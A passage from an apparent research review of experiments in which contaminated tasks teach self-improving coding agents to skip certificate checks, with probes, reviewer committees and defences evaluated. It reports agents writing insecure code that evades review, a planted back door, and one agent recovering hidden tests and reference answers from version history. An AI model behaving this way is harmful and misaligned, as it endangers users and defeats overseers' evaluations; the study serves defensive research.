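The insecure agents had perfect scores, just like the agents that improved on clean tasks. The agents that stayed safe despite the contaminated tasks scored 60% or less. An owner who chose between the contaminated versions by score would therefore always have picked an insecure one.

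#### What the reviewers approved

SICA's review committee, three language models with different instructions, did not stop the habit either. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed a proposal to skip the check in every case. They objected only to the edit's complexity and to how SICA had tested it.

In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent that wrote the revisions called the new instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it to cases that needed it. The committee responded by asking for simpler wording, and the unconditional instruction remained in the final version.

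The reviewers were judging whether an edit would improve the agent, and by that standard this edit was good. Their approval therefore does not contradict the high accuracy of the auditors in the previous section, which had a list of violations to look for. However, an auditor checking for tampering could also reasonably pass this edit, because skipping a certificate check does not interfere with how versions are run, scored, selected or recorded, and so might not break any of the seven obligations.

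### Held-out security probes

The new tasks exposed the habit because they tested something the score did not, in situations where the habit was wrong. Roesner and Kohno also tested whether the habit appeared only in tasks that resembled the original benchmark. They wrote five tasks, such as installing a package or finding a city's coordinates, in which fetching a page was a minor step, and ran each three times. The starting agents wrote no insecure code in 15 attempts. The contaminated agents wrote insecure code in 13 to 15 of 15 attempts when the description mentioned HTTPS, the secure web protocol, and in 10 to 15 when only the address indicated HTTPS. They also completed the tasks, so a test of whether the program worked would not have detected the insecure code.

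A probe needs a comparison with the starting agent because models write some kinds of insecure code even before self-improvement. In preliminary tests of other flaws, the starting agent with gpt-oss-120b left out an access check in 6 of 10 attempts at clean tasks. With Qwen3.5-397B, it mishandled redirected web requests in 8 of 10. Without these baselines, an owner would have blamed self-improvement for both flaws.

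The number of attempts determines how rare a habit the probe can find. If attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one insecure result is:

| Share of attempts with insecure code | In 10 attempts | In 30 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

Thirty attempts are plenty for a habit as strong as the one in these experiments, although here they covered only ten different tasks.

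The agent must also be unable to access the probes and their answers. In preliminary runs, Sonnet 4.5 recovered hidden tests and reference solutions from the version history that HyperAgents had left in the agent's working folder. Roesner and Kohno found the same leak in the DGM and removed the history from both systems before the experiments in the table. The HyperAgents developers confirmed the problem. The older models in the original HyperAgents experiments may not have exploited it, so upgrading a model can expose an existing weakness in the evaluation.

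### Whether further improvement removes the habit

An owner who discovers the contaminated tasks might replace them and let the agent keep improving. Roesner and Kohno tried this with one contaminated agent from each system. Each agent continued separately on four sets of tasks, for about ten more generations in the DGM variant, four in SICA and five in HyperAgents. They then repeated the 30 attempts at neutral tasks.

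| Tasks used for further improvement | DGM variant | SICA | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contaminated tasks, as a control | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean versions of the same tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A benchmark aimed at this habit | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The small differences between the first three rows are no larger than chance would produce. Clean tasks had no effect because skipping the check did not lower the score on them.

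The failure of the security benchmark is more surprising. The benchmark was CWEval, the source of the flaw types in Shao and colleagues' tool experiment, plus a task on certificate checks. That task did not mention HTTPS, even in an address, so it triggered the habit only about half the time, and the agents could often pass it without losing the habit. The neutral tasks did mention HTTPS and continued to trigger the habit. After this further improvement, SICA scored 100% on the security benchmark but still wrote insecure code in all 30 neutral attempts. A good score on a general security test is therefore weak evidence that a particular habit has gone.

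The targeted benchmark worked much better because it resembled the original tasks and penalised insecure code. But it required knowing about the habit, and it did not always remove the habit's source. The DGM variant wrote a second, secure tool but kept the insecure one and still sometimes used it. SICA kept a weaker instruction that let it skip the check in certain cases. Only HyperAgents deleted the instruction. SICA and HyperAgents both scored 0 of 30 on the probe, so the difference between the weakened instruction and the deleted one did not show in the scores, but it was clear from reading the two scaffolds.

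#### Other defences

Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer to SICA's committee, with instructions to veto any revision that raised a security problem. The reviewer approved the first insecure revision, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its evaluation, and the resulting version wrote insecure code on half of the neutral tasks. In the next generation the reviewer objected, and the agent's code on those tasks was then safe. It is hard to know from only one run how reliable such a reviewer would be. They suggest giving it a veto that the program enforces regardless of the score.

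They also tested whether a task name could prompt an agent to be careful, and found that it did not do so reliably. A contaminated HyperAgents version skipped the certificate check even in a function called `secure_fetch`.

Shao and colleagues tried adding short safety instructions to their agents:

| Added instruction | Refusals without it | Refusals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat saved lessons as reference material, not rules (SE-Agent) | 54.4% | 66.9% |
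| Consider safety when choosing an answer (AFlow) | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Refuse to package an outside project if it is unsafe (Qwen3-235B) | 7.3% | 69.0% |

The first two instructions recovered only part of the loss. In the test behind the third row, agents had to build tools from public software projects that contained hidden malicious code. The improvement was large, but nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through. An owner would also need to know the false-alarm rate on harmless projects.

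Conventional security scanners may be a better first check for obvious flaws. Roesner and Kohno expect them to find the unconditional certificate bypass easily, and Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each new tool before the agent can reuse it. Neither group tested this. A scanner could find flawed code in a tool but would be less suited to checking an instruction in English or a workflow that only biases the agent towards answering rather than refusing.

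### Where contamination failed

The DGM result applies to a modified version of the system, not the published one. In early tests, the original DGM did not propose tools that would carry the habit, because its diagnosis prompt asks for general improvements and discourages solutions to particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt to encourage reusable code for recurring problems, which an outsider who only supplies tasks could not have done. SICA and HyperAgents have more open-ended prompts and needed no such change, although HyperAgents ran with the version-history leak removed.

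The difference suggests, but does not prove, that a prompt written to prevent overfitting can also protect against contamination, because the systems also differ in how they edit themselves and which models they used. Sonnet 4.5 resisted the contaminated tasks in the DGM variant but not in SICA or HyperAgents, so choosing a stronger model was not enough on its own. Sonnet 4.5 was a frontier model in late 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

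The experiments also included few runs. Thirty insecure results out of 30 are strong evidence about one agent, but that agent is only one case for estimating how often self-improvement produces the habit. SICA and HyperAgents acquired the habit in all five contaminated runs, which is consistent with a true rate as low as about 55%. Each row of the persistence experiment covers only one continuation per system.

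Other habits were less consistent. The researchers contaminated each system once with tasks that encouraged it to skip the signature check on login data. The DGM variant then skipped the check in 43 of 48 neutral attempts, HyperAgents in 35 and SICA in 15. The starting agents never skipped it. The researchers mostly failed to teach the agents a deliberate back door. The back door appeared in 12 of 30 attempts by one agent from the DGM variant, but SICA and HyperAgents did not adopt it within the four generations tested.

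The agents in these experiments improved themselves only on contaminated tasks. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few such tasks in a large, otherwise normal benchmark would have the same effect.

### How the habit differs from Thompson's back door

Roesner and Kohno present their work as a new version of Thompson's question about how far to trust a program that helps to build its own successor. Thompson's back door and the agents' habit of writing insecure code can both survive many generations and affect code that the program writes for other people. But *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) notes that Thompson's back door remains after the malicious code is removed from the compiler's source. The agents' habit is in the scaffold's source, as a tool or an instruction in plain English, so a person who reads the scaffold can in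 principle find it. When HyperAgents deleted its instruction, it stopped writing insecure code.

Rebuilding the scaffold and comparing the bytes would not expose the habit or any other fault in the source. Restoring an anchor version from before the contaminated tasks should remove the habit, since the model's weights never changed. This would avoid the need to design a benchmark that trains the habit away, but neither research group tested it.

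The source is easier to inspect than Thompson's binary, but it predicts the agent's behaviour less reliably. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, SICA's instruction was to provide a way to skip the check "when needed", but the agent skipped it in all 30 neutral attempts. In one contaminated run of the DGM variant, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that skipped the check by default, but never used the tool. A reviewer reading the source would probably have underestimated the effect of the first edit and overestimated that of the second.

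A single test with the right password would have revealed Thompson's back door, but an agent may show an unsafe habit only some of the time. After the targeted benchmark, a single attempt by the DGM variant would have looked safe about 73% of the time. A new model might also start using an insecure tool that the old one didn't use, so an owner who changes the model should repeat these probes as well as the scoring.
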